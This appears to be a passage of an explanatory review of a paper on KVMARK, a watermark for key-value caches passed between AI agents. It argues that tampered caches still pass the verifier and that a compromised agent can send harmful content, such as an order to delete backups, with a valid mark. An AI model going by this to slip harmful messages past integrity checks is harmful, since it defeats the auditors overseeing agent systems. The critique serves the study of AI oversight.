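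The paper reports 100% detection under attack, but this seems to mean that the verifier still found the mark in altered caches, not that it detected the damage. A cache passes if its score is above 0.01. In one attack, noise added to the values cut the pipeline's accuracy from 92.4% to 0% but lowered the average score only from 0.307 to 0.291, so the ruined caches would pass. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because a harmful change can score higher than a harmless one. Rounding the cache to 8 bits did no harm to accuracy and gave a score of 0.296, while another attack cut accuracy to 1.4% and left the score at 0.302.

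The mark did help locate damage when Beheshti and Xu compared each layer's score with the score from an unaltered copy. But the verifier would need to know what each layer's score should be, and an auditor with the unaltered copy could compare the two caches directly. An ordinary cryptographic check looks better for detecting changes in transit, because it fails if a single bit is different.

Neither kind of check tests what a message means. If a planner sends an order to delete the backups and nobody interferes with it, the order arrives with a valid mark. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that KVMARK can't detect a compromised agent that reads its inputs, marks its cache correctly and fills it with harmful content. An integrity mark still helps an auditor, because a decoded message is worthless as evidence if somebody could have swapped the vector.

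Defences against inversion, such as LCGuard, also hinder the auditor. An operator could give her an encrypted copy of each cache made before LCGuard changed it, but her archive would then contain the details that LCGuard was supposed to protect.
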